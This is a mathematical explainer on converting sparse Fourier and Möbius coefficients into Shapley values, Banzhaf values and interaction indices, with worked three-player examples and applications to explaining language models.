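# Computing Shapley values and interaction indices from sparse Fourier and Möbius coefficients

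## What are spectral coefficients, and what are they converted into?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the contributors that jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain models. In that setting, the contributors might be the words of a prompt or the attention heads of a network, and the total is a number the model outputs. Computing Shapley values directly from the definition quickly becomes impractical as contributors are added, because it requires the model's output on every subset of them, and the number of subsets doubles with each new contributor.

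Spectral methods avoid most of those model runs. They write the model's output, as a function of which parts are present, as a weighted sum of simple functions. The weights are the spectral coefficients. If only a few of them matter, they can be estimated from a moderate number of model runs, and closed formulas then convert them into Shapley values and several related scores. Two families of simple functions are commonly used, and their weights are called Fourier coefficients and Möbius coefficients.

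### Players, masks and the value function

A player is one unit that an experimenter can keep or remove, and N = {1, ..., n} is the set of all players. The value function f, or game, gives the model's scalar output f(S) when exactly the players in S ⊆ N are present. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses value functions to represent a model's prediction on a masked input, the loss of a model trained only on the data points in S, and the outcome of an intervention in a causal model.

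*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. The sentence has six words, so n = 6. To evaluate f at S = {1, 2, 4, 5, 6}, we replace the third word, "never", with a neutral mask token, feed the sentence to a sentiment classifier and record the logit (the raw score) of the class "positive". The score is positive when all six words are present and negative when "never" is masked. An earlier paper, *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024), computed the effects of word groups in this sentence for the language model BERT. "Never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect alone, but the pair added a large positive effect, which a list of six single-word scores cannot show separately. When the model writes text instead of classifying it, f must be a different scalar, and a common choice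 is a measure of how probable the model's original answer remains under the mask.

The players can also be parts of the model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used attention heads as players. These are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. For a group of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they set the output of every head outside S to zero and defined f(S) as the model's resulting accuracy on US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, so f describes behaviour over a whole set of questions. In a third experiment, they used CIFAR-10 training images as players. This takes much more computation, because each value of f(S) requires training a new model.

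The definition of f includes a choice of what replaces a "removed" player. A word can be replaced with a mask token, an image patch with a blurred version of itself, or an attention head's output with zero. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), the players are the query, key and value channels of a single attention head, and a "removed" channel carries the signal from a contrasting prompt instead of the original one. A different replacement gives a different f and therefore different attributions. The formulas below take f as given, so they cannot correct a poor choice.

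### The Shapley and Banzhaf values

Player i's marginal contribution to a set S that does not contain it is f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S). Both values average these contributions, with different weights. The Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ p(|S|) · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over all S ⊆ N∖{i},

where p(k) = 1 / (n · C(n−1, k)) and C(n−1, k) counts the subsets of size k among the other players. Each size of S thus gets the same total weight, 1/n, shared equally among the sets of that size. An equivalent description is that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and φ(i) is the average change in f at the moment when i arrives.

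The Banzhaf value weights all 2^(n−1) subsets of the other players equally:

β(i) = 2^−(n−1) · Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over all S ⊆ N∖{i}.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies four axioms: efficiency (the scores add up to f(N) − f(∅)), symmetry (interchangeable players get equal scores), dummy (a player who never changes the output gets zero), and linearity (the scores for a sum of games are the sums of the scores for each game). The Banzhaf value satisfies all of them except efficiency. Spectral methods depend on linearity because it lets them find the scores for f by adding up the scores for its building blocks.

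The running example from here on is a game with three players, where f({1,2}) = 4, f({1,2,3}) = 12 and f(S) = 0 for the other six sets. Players 1 and 2 create value only together, and player 3 adds value only when both are present.

For n = 3, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. Player 1 adds 0 to the empty set, 4 to {2}, 0 to {3} and 12 to {2,3}, so φ(1) = 4/6 + 12/3 = 14/3. Player 2 gets the same by symmetry. Player 3 adds 8 to {1,2} and nothing to the other sets, so φ(3) = 8/3. The three scores sum to 12, as efficiency requires. The Banzhaf values are (4 + 12)/4 = 4 for players 1 and 2 and 8/4 = 2 for player 3, so they sum to 10.

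This calculation used all eight values of f. In general, the sum for a single player runs over 2^(n−1) sets and uses two values of f for each, or 2^n in total. Every value has a nonzero weight in every player's Shapley value, so for an arbitrary f all of them are needed. The six-word review needs 64 model runs, and a game with twenty players needs about a million. For a prompt of 800 words, Kang and colleagues put the number at 2^800, which is too many to run. They point out that Shapley software exists because the functions people care about are not arbitrary, in that large groups of inputs seldom interact significantly all at once. The two expansions make it possible to use this observation in calculations.

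### Two ways to write the same function

A value function is a list of 2^n numbers, so 2^n suitably chosen simple functions can represent any value function exactly and uniquely.

The first choice is the AND function. For a set T, it equals 1 if every player in T is present and 0 otherwise. The weight of this function is the Möbius coefficient a(T), and the expansion is

f(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

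Inverting it gives a(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∖T| f(T), again summed over T ⊆ S. For two players, a({1,2}) = f({1,2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅), which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. Game theorists call the AND functions unanimity games and their weights Harsanyi dividends.

In the running example, a({1,2}) = 4 and a({1,2,3}) = 12 − 4 = 8, because the game's other values are all zero. The remaining six coefficients are zero, so the game is a weighted sum of two ANDs.

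The second choice is the parity function χ_T(S) = (−1)^|S∩T|. It equals +1 if an even number of the players in T are present and −1 if an odd number are. Its weight is the Fourier coefficient F(T), also known as the Walsh–Hadamard coefficient:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all T ⊆ N.

The inverse is F(T) = 2^−n · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), summed over all S ⊆ N. The full list of Fourier coefficients is called the spectrum of f. The order of a Fourier or Möbius coefficient is the number of players in its set.

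The only nonzero values of f are f({1,2}) = 4 and f({1,2,3}) = 12. For T = {3}, the 4 is added because {1,2} does not contain player 3, and the 12 is subtracted because {1,2,3} does. Hence F({3}) = (4 − 12)/8 = −1. The other seven coefficients are computed the same way.

| Set | Value f | Möbius coefficient a | Fourier coefficient F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| {1} | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | −2 |
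| {3} | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 12 | 8 | −1 |

F(∅) = 2 is the average of f over all eight sets. The first-order coefficients are negative although all three players help, because the parity function of a single player is −1 when the player is present. F({i}) is therefore half of the average output without i minus the average output with i. For player 3, those averages are 1 and 3, so F({3}) = (1 − 3)/2 = −1.

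Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, shows that the parity functions are orthonormal when the inner product of two functions is the average of their product over all subsets. A parity coefficient can therefore be computed by averaging the product of the set function and the corresponding parity function. This method doesn't work for AND coefficients because the AND functions are not orthogonal. With two players, for example, the ANDs of {1} and {2} have inner product 1/4.

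### Converting between the two

Each family converts into the other with one substitution per player. Let x_i be 1 if player i is present and 0 if not, and let χ_i be the parity function of player i alone. Then χ_i = 1 − 2x_i, so x_i = (1 − χ_i)/2.

The AND of the players in S is the product of their x_i. Substituting, it becomes the product of the factors (1 − χ_i)/2 over i in S. Multiplying out picks either 1 or −χ_i from each factor, and the product of the chosen χ_i is the parity function χ_T of the chosen set T. The AND of S is therefore

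2^−|S| · Σ (−1)^|T| χ_T, summed over all T ⊆ S.

Weight each AND by its a(S), add them up, and collect everything that multiplies a given χ_T. The result is

F(T) = (−1)^|T| · Σ 2^−|S| a(S), summed over all S ⊇ T.

For the other direction, χ_T is the product of the factors (1 − 2x_i) over i in T. Multiplying out gives the sum of (−2)^|S| times the AND of S, over all S ⊆ T. Collecting terms as before,

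a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all T ⊇ S.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive the same two formulas differently. They substitute the Möbius expansion into the definition of F(T), and an alternating binomial sum cancels every term except those with S ⊇ T.

Both conversions hold in the running game. Player 3 belongs only to the AND of all three players, so F({3}) = −(8/8) = −1. Players 1 and 2 belong to both ANDs, so F({1,2}) = 4/4 + 8/8 = 2. Converting back gives a({1,2}) = 4 · (2 − 1) = 4 and a({3}) = −2 · (−1 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 0.

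A game with few nonzero Möbius coefficients can have many nonzero Fourier coefficients, and vice versa. The running game has two nonzero Möbius coefficients and eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, because an AND of k players expands into all 2^k parity functions on those players. Likewise, a parity function of k players expands into 2^k ANDs. These expansions stay small when the orders are low, since an AND of three players has only eight parity terms. Conversion also preserves the maximum order. As Fumagalli and colleagues note, ANDs of order up to k generate exactly the same functions as parities of order up to k.

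The factor (−2)^|S| in the second formula doubles any error in the F(T) once for each player in S. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues report that the Möbius algorithm from their 2024 paper fails in practice because the non-orthogonal basis amplifies noise. They recommend estimating in the Fourier basis and generating the ANDs from the result.

### Conventions that cause errors

These formulas assume that S is the set of players who are present. Some authors use the set of removed players instead, which is easy to miss because the transform looks the same. If R is the set of removed players, the function becomes g(R) = f(N∖R). Since |(N∖R) ∩ T| = |T| − |R ∩ T|, this change multiplies each parity function, and therefore each coefficient, by (−1)^|T|, so only the coefficients of odd order change sign.

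In the running game, F({1}), F({2}), F({3}) and F({1,2,3}) then become 2, 2, 1 and 1. If someone puts these into the conversion above without noticing the change, the pair {1,2} gets 4 · (2 + 1) = 12 instead of 4, and player 3 gets −2 · (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = −8 instead of 0. The sign errors in the inputs therefore change the magnitudes of the outputs. The wrong numbers don't look odd, and are in fact the Möbius coefficients of g, the game of taking players away.

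A reader of *SPEX* can make this mistake because the paper uses S in two ways. Kang and colleagues first let S denote the words replaced by the mask token, so S = {3} masks "never" in the review. A few lines later, they encode S as a binary vector with a 1 for each member of S, but a 0 now means that the word is masked, so S is the set of kept words. Their formulas for converting to Möbius, Shapley and Banzhaf scores hold only under the second definition. Butler and colleagues, an overlapping team, define S as the retained features from the start.

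The same sign flip can arise from the choice of −1 or +1 to represent presence. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) follows a common convention in computer science, where each player is a variable with value −1 or +1 and the basis function of a set is the product of its variables. These products are the parity functions above if −1 stands for "present". If +1 does, they are what Grabisch calls Walsh functions, and all odd-order coefficients have the opposite sign.

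Papers also scale the coefficients differently. This section puts the factor 2^−n in the forward transform. *Degree is Important* (2025), a paper on Boolean functions in cryptography, uses a plain sum with no factor (and sums the signs (−1)^f(x) where this section sums the values of f). *Game Theoretic Interaction and Decision* (2017), which treats games with the mathematics of quantum systems, uses a factor of 1/√2 per player, which splits the scaling evenly between the forward and inverse transforms. The running game's F(∅), which is 2 here, would be 16 as a plain sum and about 5.7 with the split factor. The letter F also has different meanings. It stands for Fourier coefficients in *SPEX* and for Möbius coefficients in *Learning to Understand*, though largely the same people wrote both papers.

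Two identities from Grabisch can reveal most of these mistakes, and checking them takes only a few model runs. The coefficient F(∅) should equal the average output over uniformly random masks, which tests the scale. The sum of all coefficients should equal f(∅), the output with every player removed, which tests the sign convention. In the running game, the correct sum is 0, but flipping the signs of the odd-order coefficients changes it to 12, which is f(N). Estimated coefficients will satisfy both identities only approximately, but f(∅) and f(N) usually differ enough for the sign test to work.

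### Where the coefficients come from

Computing a spectrum by its definition would need all 2^n model runs, so in practice the coefficients are estimates. Sparse-transform algorithms such as *SPEX* choose the masks in an algebraic pattern that lets a decoder locate the few large coefficients. For the Möbius case, Kang and colleagues prove that if only K coefficients are nonzero, their positions are random, and K is not too large, a number of runs proportional to K·n suffices in the limit. The alternative is to fit a proxy, such as the boosted decision trees of *ProxySPEX*, to the model's outputs under random masks and extract the coefficients from the proxy. Both approaches make all their model queries at this stage, and the later conversion is arithmetic on the stored list of coefficients. As *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) points out, the exponentially long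 sum in the Shapley formula disappears once that list is sparse. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, *SPEX* returned about 114 coefficients on average, so the sum for a word's Shapley value has at most about that many terms, compared with at least 2^127 in the definition.

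## How do the coefficients give Shapley and Banzhaf values?

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are linear, so we only need to find each player's score in a single AND function and in a single parity function. The AND functions are easier.

### From Möbius coefficients

Suppose the players arrive in random order. The AND function of a set S stays at 0 until the last member of S arrives, and then it jumps to 1, so that member gets the whole gain. Each of the |S| members is equally likely to be last, which gives each of them a Shapley value of 1/|S|. A player outside S never changes the function and gets 0. Multiplying by a(S) and adding up the ANDs gives

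φ(i) = Σ a(S) / |S|, summed over all S that contain i.

The players in S split a(S) equally. The coefficient a(S) is called the "Harsanyi dividend" because it is distributed among the members of S. The constant a(∅) drops out because the empty set has no members.

For the Banzhaf value, consider a member i of S and a random subset of the other players. Adding i changes the AND from 0 to 1 only if the subset already contains the other |S| − 1 members, and this happens with probability 1/2^(|S|−1). Hence

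β(i) = Σ a(S) / 2^(|S|−1), summed over all S that contain i.

The running game has a({1,2}) = 4 and a({1,2,3}) = 8. The Shapley values are 4/2 + 8/3 = 14/3 for players 1 and 2 and 8/3 for player 3. The Banzhaf values are 4/2 + 8/4 = 4 for players 1 and 2 and 8/4 = 2 for player 3. Both sets of values match those computed from the definitions.

The two rules agree on single players and pairs, where both divide the coefficient by 1 and 2 respectively, but differ from order three on. When three players share a coefficient, each gets a third of it under the Shapley rule but only a quarter under the Banzhaf rule, which leaves a quarter unassigned. In the running game, this unassigned quarter is 8/4 = 2, the difference between the Shapley total of 12 and the Banzhaf total of 10. The Shapley shares of each a(S) add up to a(S), so the Shapley values sum to f(N) − f(∅), the total of all the Möbius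 coefficients except a(∅).

Plischke, Borgonovo and Rabitti (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis with Shapley Effects*, apply the same formula to simulators with uncertain inputs. The players are the inputs, and f(S) is the part of the output's variance that the inputs in S account for. In their three-input example, the total variance is 100. Input 1 alone accounts for 31, input 2 for 44 and input 3 for 0, but inputs 1 and 3 together account for 56. The pair {1,3} therefore has the coefficient 56 − 31 − 0 = 25, and the only other nonzero coefficients are 31 for input 1 and 44 for input 2. Inputs 1 and 3 each get half of the 25, so input 1 gets 31 + 12.5 = 43.5, input 2 gets 44 and input 3 gets 12.5.

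The Möbius coefficients also bound the Shapley value. A player i contributes a({i}) when arriving first and the sum of all a(S) with i in S when arriving last. If no Möbius coefficient is negative, the Shapley value lies between the first-arrival contribution and the average of the two contributions, because i receives at most half the coefficient of any group of two or more. If the game has no coefficients above order two, the Shapley value equals the average, whatever the signs. Input 3 adds 0 when it arrives first and 100 − 75 = 25 when it arrives last, so the average is again 12.5. In the running game, the average for player 3 is (0 + 8)/2 = 4, which is higher than the Shapley value because the 8 is the coefficient of a group of three.

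### From Fourier coefficients

The conversion from the previous section, a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T) over all T ⊇ S, turns both formulas into Fourier formulas. In the Banzhaf formula the powers of two nearly cancel, since (−2)^|S| / 2^(|S|−1) = 2 · (−1)^|S|. This leaves a double sum over S and T. Collecting everything that multiplies a given F(T) gives

β(i) = 2 · Σ F(T) · [Σ (−1)^|S|],

where the outer sum runs over all T that contain i, and the inner sum over all S with i ∈ S ⊆ T.

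Suppose T has another member j. The sets S then form pairs that differ only in whether they include j, and the two terms of each pair cancel. The inner sum is therefore zero unless T = {i}, when it has the single term −1. So

β(i) = −2F({i}).

This fits the earlier reading of F({i}) as half the difference obtained by subtracting the average output with i from the average output without i. It also means that computing Banzhaf values requires only the n first-order coefficients.

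The same reordering for the Shapley value gives

φ(i) = Σ F(T) · c(T), summed over all T that contain i,

where c(T) is the sum of (−2)^|S| / |S| over all S with i ∈ S ⊆ T. Write t for the size of T. There are C(t−1, s−1) such sets S of size s, because i is already in S and the other s − 1 members come from the remaining t − 1. Hence

c(T) = Σ C(t−1, s−1) · (−2)^s / s, summed over s = 1, ..., t.

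Without the s in the denominator, the binomial theorem would give the answer at once. Kang and colleagues remove it with an integral, in a more general calculation that covers groups of players too. The integral of x^(s−1) from 0 to −2 is (−2)^s / s, so each term of the sum can be replaced with an integral:

1. c(T) = ∫ Σ C(t−1, s−1) · x^(s−1) dx, with x running from 0 to −2.
2. By the binomial theorem, the sum under the integral is (1 + x)^(t−1).
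3. An antiderivative of (1 + x)^(t−1) is (1 + x)^t / t. It equals (−1)^t / t at x = −2 and 1/t at x = 0.
4. Therefore c(T) = ((−1)^t − 1) / t.

If t is even, c(T) is 0. If t is odd, it is −2/t. The Shapley value is

φ(i) = −2 · Σ F(T) / |T|, summed over all T of odd size that contain i.

Small cases are easy to check by hand. When T has two elements, c(T) = −2 + 4/2 = 0. When it has three, c(T) = −2 + 2 · (4/2) − 8/3 = −2/3.

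In the running game, player 1 belongs to two odd-sized sets, {1} and {1,2,3}, with coefficients −2 and −1. Its Shapley value is −2 · (−2 − 1/3) = 14/3, and player 2's is the same. Player 3's Shapley value is −2 · (−1 − 1/3) = 8/3. The three pair coefficients (2, 1 and 1) do not affect these values. The Banzhaf values are −2 · (−2) = 4 for players 1 and 2 and −2 · (−1) = 2 for player 3.

| Coefficients | Shapley value of i | Banzhaf value of i |
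|---|---|---|
| Möbius | Σ a(S)/\|S\| over S containing i | Σ a(S)/2^(\|S\|−1) over S containing i |
| Fourier | −2 · Σ F(T)/\|T\| over odd-sized T containing i | −2 · F({i}) |

*SPEX* omits the factor −2 from the Shapley formula in an overview table but includes it in the full derivation. Without that factor, the formula gives −7/3, −7/3 and −4/3 for the running game, so every score has the wrong sign and half the correct magnitude. Adding up the scores reveals the mistake, because they sum to −6 instead of f(N) − f(∅) = 12.

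### The integral as an average over masking rates

The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed that the Shapley value of any game is an integral along the main diagonal of a cube, as *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) recounts. Each point in the cube assigns each of the n players a probability of being present, independently of the others, and the expected output is a function of these probabilities. On the diagonal, all players have the same probability q. The Shapley value of player i is the derivative of the expected output with respect to i's probability, integrated along the diagonal from q = 0 to q = 1.

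For the AND of S, the expected output on the diagonal is q^|S|. The derivative for one member is q^(|S|−1), and its integral is 1/|S|, which is the equal split from before. For the parity function of T, the expected output is (1 − 2q)^|T|, and the derivative for one member is −2(1 − 2q)^(|T|−1). Substituting x = −2q gives the integral in step 2.

The Banzhaf value is the same derivative at q = 1/2. At that point, the AND gives 1/2^(|S|−1), and the parity function gives 0 unless T is {i}. So a word's Banzhaf value measures its effect when each other word is masked with probability 1/2, while its Shapley value averages the effect over all masking rates. The two can differ only if i belongs to a set of odd order 3 or higher with a nonzero Fourier coefficient. In the running game, the only such set is {1,2,3}, and it adds −2 · (−1)/3 = 2/3 to every player's Shapley value.

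### Why even orders drop out

A symmetry explains more directly than the algebra why even-order coefficients cancel. Replacing a set S with its complement N∖S preserves the value of a parity function of even order and flips the sign of one of odd order. Any game is therefore the sum of an even part, made of its even-order terms, and an odd part, made of its odd-order terms.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the even part has no effect on Shapley values by pairing each set with its complement. In the Shapley formula, f(S) has the weight p(|S|−1) if S contains i. The complement of S doesn't contain i, and its value has the weight −p(n−|S|). The binomial coefficients are symmetric, so these two weights are equal apart from the sign. The Shapley value can then be written as

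φ(i) = Σ p(|S|−1) · [f(S) − f(N∖S)], summed over all S that contain i.

An even function has f(S) = f(N∖S), so every bracket is zero. Plischke and colleagues also list this version of the formula, citing Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook. For player 3 in the running game, the only nonzero brackets are f({3}) − f({1,2}) = −4 and f(N) − f(∅) = 12, each with weight 1/3, so the result is again 8/3.

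The simplest game with only an even part is the XOR of two players, where the output is 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Its nonzero Fourier coefficients are F(∅) = 1/2 and F({1,2}) = −1/2. Neither has odd order, so both players have Shapley and Banzhaf values of 0. Yet adding or removing either player always changes the output. Player 1 adds 1 if it arrives first and subtracts 1 if it arrives second, and these average to zero. The Möbius coefficients also give zero, because half of the pair's coefficient of −2 cancels each player's own coefficient of 1. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a player has no effect, even though the dummy axiom guarantees that every player with no effect scores zero.

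Now suppose there are three players and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are present. The nonzero coefficients are F(∅) = 1/2 and F({1,2,3}) = −1/2, so each player's Shapley value is −2 · (−1/2)/3 = 1/3. The Banzhaf values are still zero. A pure parity effect therefore contributes to the Shapley values only if it involves an odd number of players.

Language models rarely compute an exact XOR, but a partial one can still hide an interaction. For the film-review sentence, Kang and colleagues report that single-word methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails", and the explanation doesn't show the double negative. The Möbius formula shows how this can happen with Shapley values. If "never" has a negative coefficient alone and a positive one together with "fails", its Shapley value is the negative coefficient plus half the positive one. The value is positive when that half outweighs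 the negative coefficient.

The odd part also determines the total. Adding up the Shapley values counts each odd-sized T once for each of its members, and the division by |T| cancels this, so

Σ φ(i) = −2 · Σ F(T), summed over all T of odd size.

The Shapley values sum to f(N) − f(∅), as efficiency requires. Every parity function is +1 with no players present, and only the odd-order ones change to −1 with all players present, so the difference is −2 times the sum of the odd-order coefficients. In the running game these coefficients are −2, −2, −1 and −1, which sum to −6, so the total is 12.

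Both Fourier formulas use only odd-order coefficients. Confusing kept players with removed ones therefore reverses the sign of every Shapley and Banzhaf value without changing its size, so the most helpful word would appear to be the most harmful.

### Games that share Shapley values

The Shapley formula turns the 2^n coefficients of an n-player game into n numbers, so many games have the same Shapley values. Game theorists call finding all the games with given Shapley values the inverse problem, and Grabisch solves it with linear algebra. Two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference has Shapley values of zero, so it is enough to find the games whose values are all zero. Grabisch extends the Shapley value to an invertible transform with one number for every set of players, then gets all of these games by keeping the single-player numbers at zero and varying the rest.

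For three players, his solution has five free parameters: a constant, one for each pair and one for the group of three. For n players, it has 2^n − n. A game with 20 players can therefore change in 1,048,556 independent directions without affecting any of the 20 scores.

Setting Grabisch's parameter for the pair {1,2} to 6 and the others to 0 gives the XOR game again, rescaled and shifted. The output is 1 when players 1 and 2 are both present or both absent, and −2 otherwise. If the parameter for the group of three is 6 and the others are 0, the output is 1 for each single player, −1 for each pair, and 0 for the empty and full sets. This game has no even part. Its coefficients are 1/4 for each single player and −3/4 for the group of three, so the Shapley value is −2 · (1/4 − 1/4) = 0 for everyone. Shapley values can therefore lose information about the odd part as well as the even part, because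 odd-order coefficients can cancel one another.

Adding this game to the running game makes the difference concrete:

| Players present | Running game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One of 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 3 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 0 | −1 |
| {1,2,3} | 12 | 12 |

The Shapley values are 14/3, 14/3 and 8/3 in both games. However, in the altered game player 3 is helpful alone and harmful when it joins only player 1 or only player 2, while in the original it is neither. The Banzhaf values fall from 4, 4 and 2 in the original game to 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5 in the altered one.

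Different games can also have the same Banzhaf values, and these cases are easier to describe in Fourier terms. Since β(i) = −2F({i}), two games have the same Banzhaf values exactly when they have the same first-order coefficients, whatever their other coefficients are. For any list of Banzhaf values, Grabisch gives a game that has them, in which a coalition's worth is half the sum of its members' Banzhaf values minus half the sum of the other players'. This is the game whose only nonzero Fourier coefficients are F({i}) = −β(i)/2.

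The list of coefficients is worth keeping after the conversion, because it can't be recovered from the scores.

### What the conversion costs

To compute all the Shapley values from a stored list of Fourier coefficients, a program starts every player's score at zero and goes through the list once, skipping sets of even size. For each odd-sized set T, it computes −2F(T)/|T| and adds it to the score of every member of T. The number of additions is the total size of the odd-sized sets, which is 6 in the running game. Fumagalli and colleagues state that the amount of computation is at most proportional to n times the number of coefficients, with the worst case occurring when the sets contain most of the players. The procedure for Möbius coefficients is similar, but it includes sets of every size.

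When starting from Fourier coefficients, using the Fourier formula directly also takes less computation than generating the ANDs first. One parity function of order five expands into 31 ANDs with at least one player, whereas the direct formula requires five additions.

For the film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words in *SPEX*, the method returned about 82 coefficients on average, and its settings limited the order to roughly five. If no set had more than five words, converting these coefficients into word scores takes at most about 410 additions. At least 600 words in an average review of this length then belong to no recovered set and get a score of exactly zero. Finding the coefficients takes far more computation. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 words, the same settings required running the model on 43,008 masked inputs.

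Without sparsity, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even with efficient use of the formulas. Plischke and colleagues describe a fast algorithm that turns a complete table of 2^n values into Möbius coefficients through repeated subtractions. Splitting each coefficient equally among its inputs to get the Shapley values is then trivial. They consider exact calculation feasible up to about 15 inputs, provided that each simulator run takes almost no time. For 15 inputs, the complete table has 32,768 entries, while an older method that goes through every order of adding the inputs needs n · n! evaluations, or about 20 trillion.

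### From game theory to machine learning

The Möbius formula is nearly as old as the Shapley value. Fumagalli and colleagues credit it to a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi on bargaining among n players. Plischke and colleagues instead cite Grabisch's work from 2006 and the 2014 paper in which the statistician Art Owen brought Shapley values into sensitivity analysis. The Fourier results came later and in a more piecemeal way. Grabisch's 2015 survey already links Fourier coefficients to Banzhaf scores, but it uses a different basis for the Shapley value, where the cancellation of even orders isn't visible.

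Machine-learning researchers first used the Shapley value to explain individual predictions in work by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko from 2010. The practice became much more common with SHAP, a method Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. These methods estimate the scores from sampled subsets. The closed formulas became useful once researchers could recover sparse coefficients for models with many inputs. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, first approximate a model with a compact Fourier representation, which is exact for decision trees, and then compute SHAP values from it with a closed formula. Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije (2025), in *Unlocking the Game*, estimate the significant Möbius coefficients of an explanation game and obtain the Shapley values in linear time. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations*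 extends the Fourier formulas to inputs that are not uniformly distributed.

Several groups noticed the odd-order result at about the same time. Fumagalli and colleagues name four earlier sources: Chris Wendler's 2023 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, the papers by Kang and colleagues and by Gorji and colleagues, and *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs* (2025), which comes from the statistics of experimental design. Fumagalli and colleagues contributed the proof by complements, which needs no Fourier analysis, and an estimator called OddSHAP, which fits only the odd part of the game.

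## How do the same coefficients give interaction indices?

Suppose the output is 1 only when players 1 and 2 are both present. Each then has a Shapley value of 1/2. If either player is enough to make the output 1, each still has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the players need each other in the first game and can replace each other in the second. An interaction index can distinguish the two games because it scores sets of players as well as single players.

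Several such indices are in use. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency determine the scores of single players, but Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *FAITH-SHAP* that many different indices satisfy the natural extensions of these axioms to sets. Each index therefore adds another requirement, and some drop the efficiency axiom. All of them can be computed from a stored spectrum without running the model again.

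### The discrete derivative

For a pair {i, j}, take a set T that contains neither player. The discrete derivative measures how much more i adds to T when j is there too:

Δ_{i,j} f(T) = f(T ∪ {i,j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T).

For a set S of any size, the definition is

Δ_S f(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) f(T ∪ L), summed over all L ⊆ S.

T is the context, meaning the other players who are already present. In the empty context, the derivative equals the Möbius coefficient a(S).

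In the running example, where f({1,2}) = 4, f({1,2,3}) = 12 and all other values are zero, the pair {1,2} has a derivative of 4 in the empty context and 12 when player 3 is present. The pair {1,3} has a derivative of 0 in the empty context and 8 when player 2 is present, and {2,3} has the same derivatives with player 1 in place of player 2 as the context. The interaction indices differ mainly in how they average these derivatives over contexts.

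The derivative is linear in f, so we only need to compute it for a single AND function and a single parity function. For the AND of a set R, the derivative is 1 if R contains S and the context contains the rest of R, and 0 otherwise. For the parity function of R, each player in S contributes a factor of −2 if they belong to R, because their arrival flips the sign, and a factor of 0 if they don't. The derivative is therefore (−2)^|S| times the parity function of R∖S if R contains S, and 0 otherwise.

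As with the single-player values, let each player outside S be present independently with probability q. The average derivative is q^(|R|−|S|) for the AND and (−2)^|S| · (1 − 2q)^(|R|−|S|) for the parity function. Different choices of q, or of weights on q, give the formulas below.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index averages the derivative over all contexts equally, which corresponds to q = 1/2. At that point the AND gives 1/2^(|R|−|S|), and the parity function gives 0 unless R = S. The index of S is therefore

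Σ a(R) / 2^(|R|−|S|), summed over all R ⊇ S, or simply (−2)^|S| · F(S).

In the running game, the interaction score of the pair {1,2} is (4 + 12)/2 = 8 from the definition, 4 + 8/2 = 8 from the Möbius coefficients, and 4 · 2 = 8 from the Fourier coefficient. So a set's Fourier coefficient is its interaction score, apart from the scale and, for sets of odd size, the sign.

Besides linearity, symmetry and dummy, the index satisfies a condition on merging players called generalized 2-efficiency. If players 1 and 3 always act as a block, the running game has two players left, and the block's Banzhaf value is (0 + 12)/2 = 6, the sum of the players' separate values, 4 and 2. The block's Shapley value is also 6, but the players' separate Shapley values sum to 22/3. The merging condition is useful if the division into players is somewhat arbitrary, as when a tokenizer splits one word into two pieces.

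Two papers give different formulas for this index. The preprint of *ProxySPEX* (Butler and colleagues) lists −2F(T) for sets of every size and cites *SPEX* (Kang and colleagues) for the derivation, but that derivation ends with (−2)^|T| · F(T). The formulas agree for single players, but for the pair {1,2} the first gives −4 instead of 8, so two players who help each other would appear to hinder each other. Averaging the two derivatives confirms that 8 is correct. Readers of the conference version can check its formula on a small game before using it.

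### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It gives every context size the same total weight, which corresponds to averaging over all q from 0 to 1. The average of q^m is 1/(m+1), and the average of (1 − 2q)^m is 1/(m+1) if m is even and 0 if m is odd. The index of S is

Σ a(R) / (|R|−|S|+1), summed over all R ⊇ S, or

(−2)^|S| · Σ F(R) / (|R|−|S|+1), summed over all R ⊇ S for which |R| and |S| are both even or both odd.

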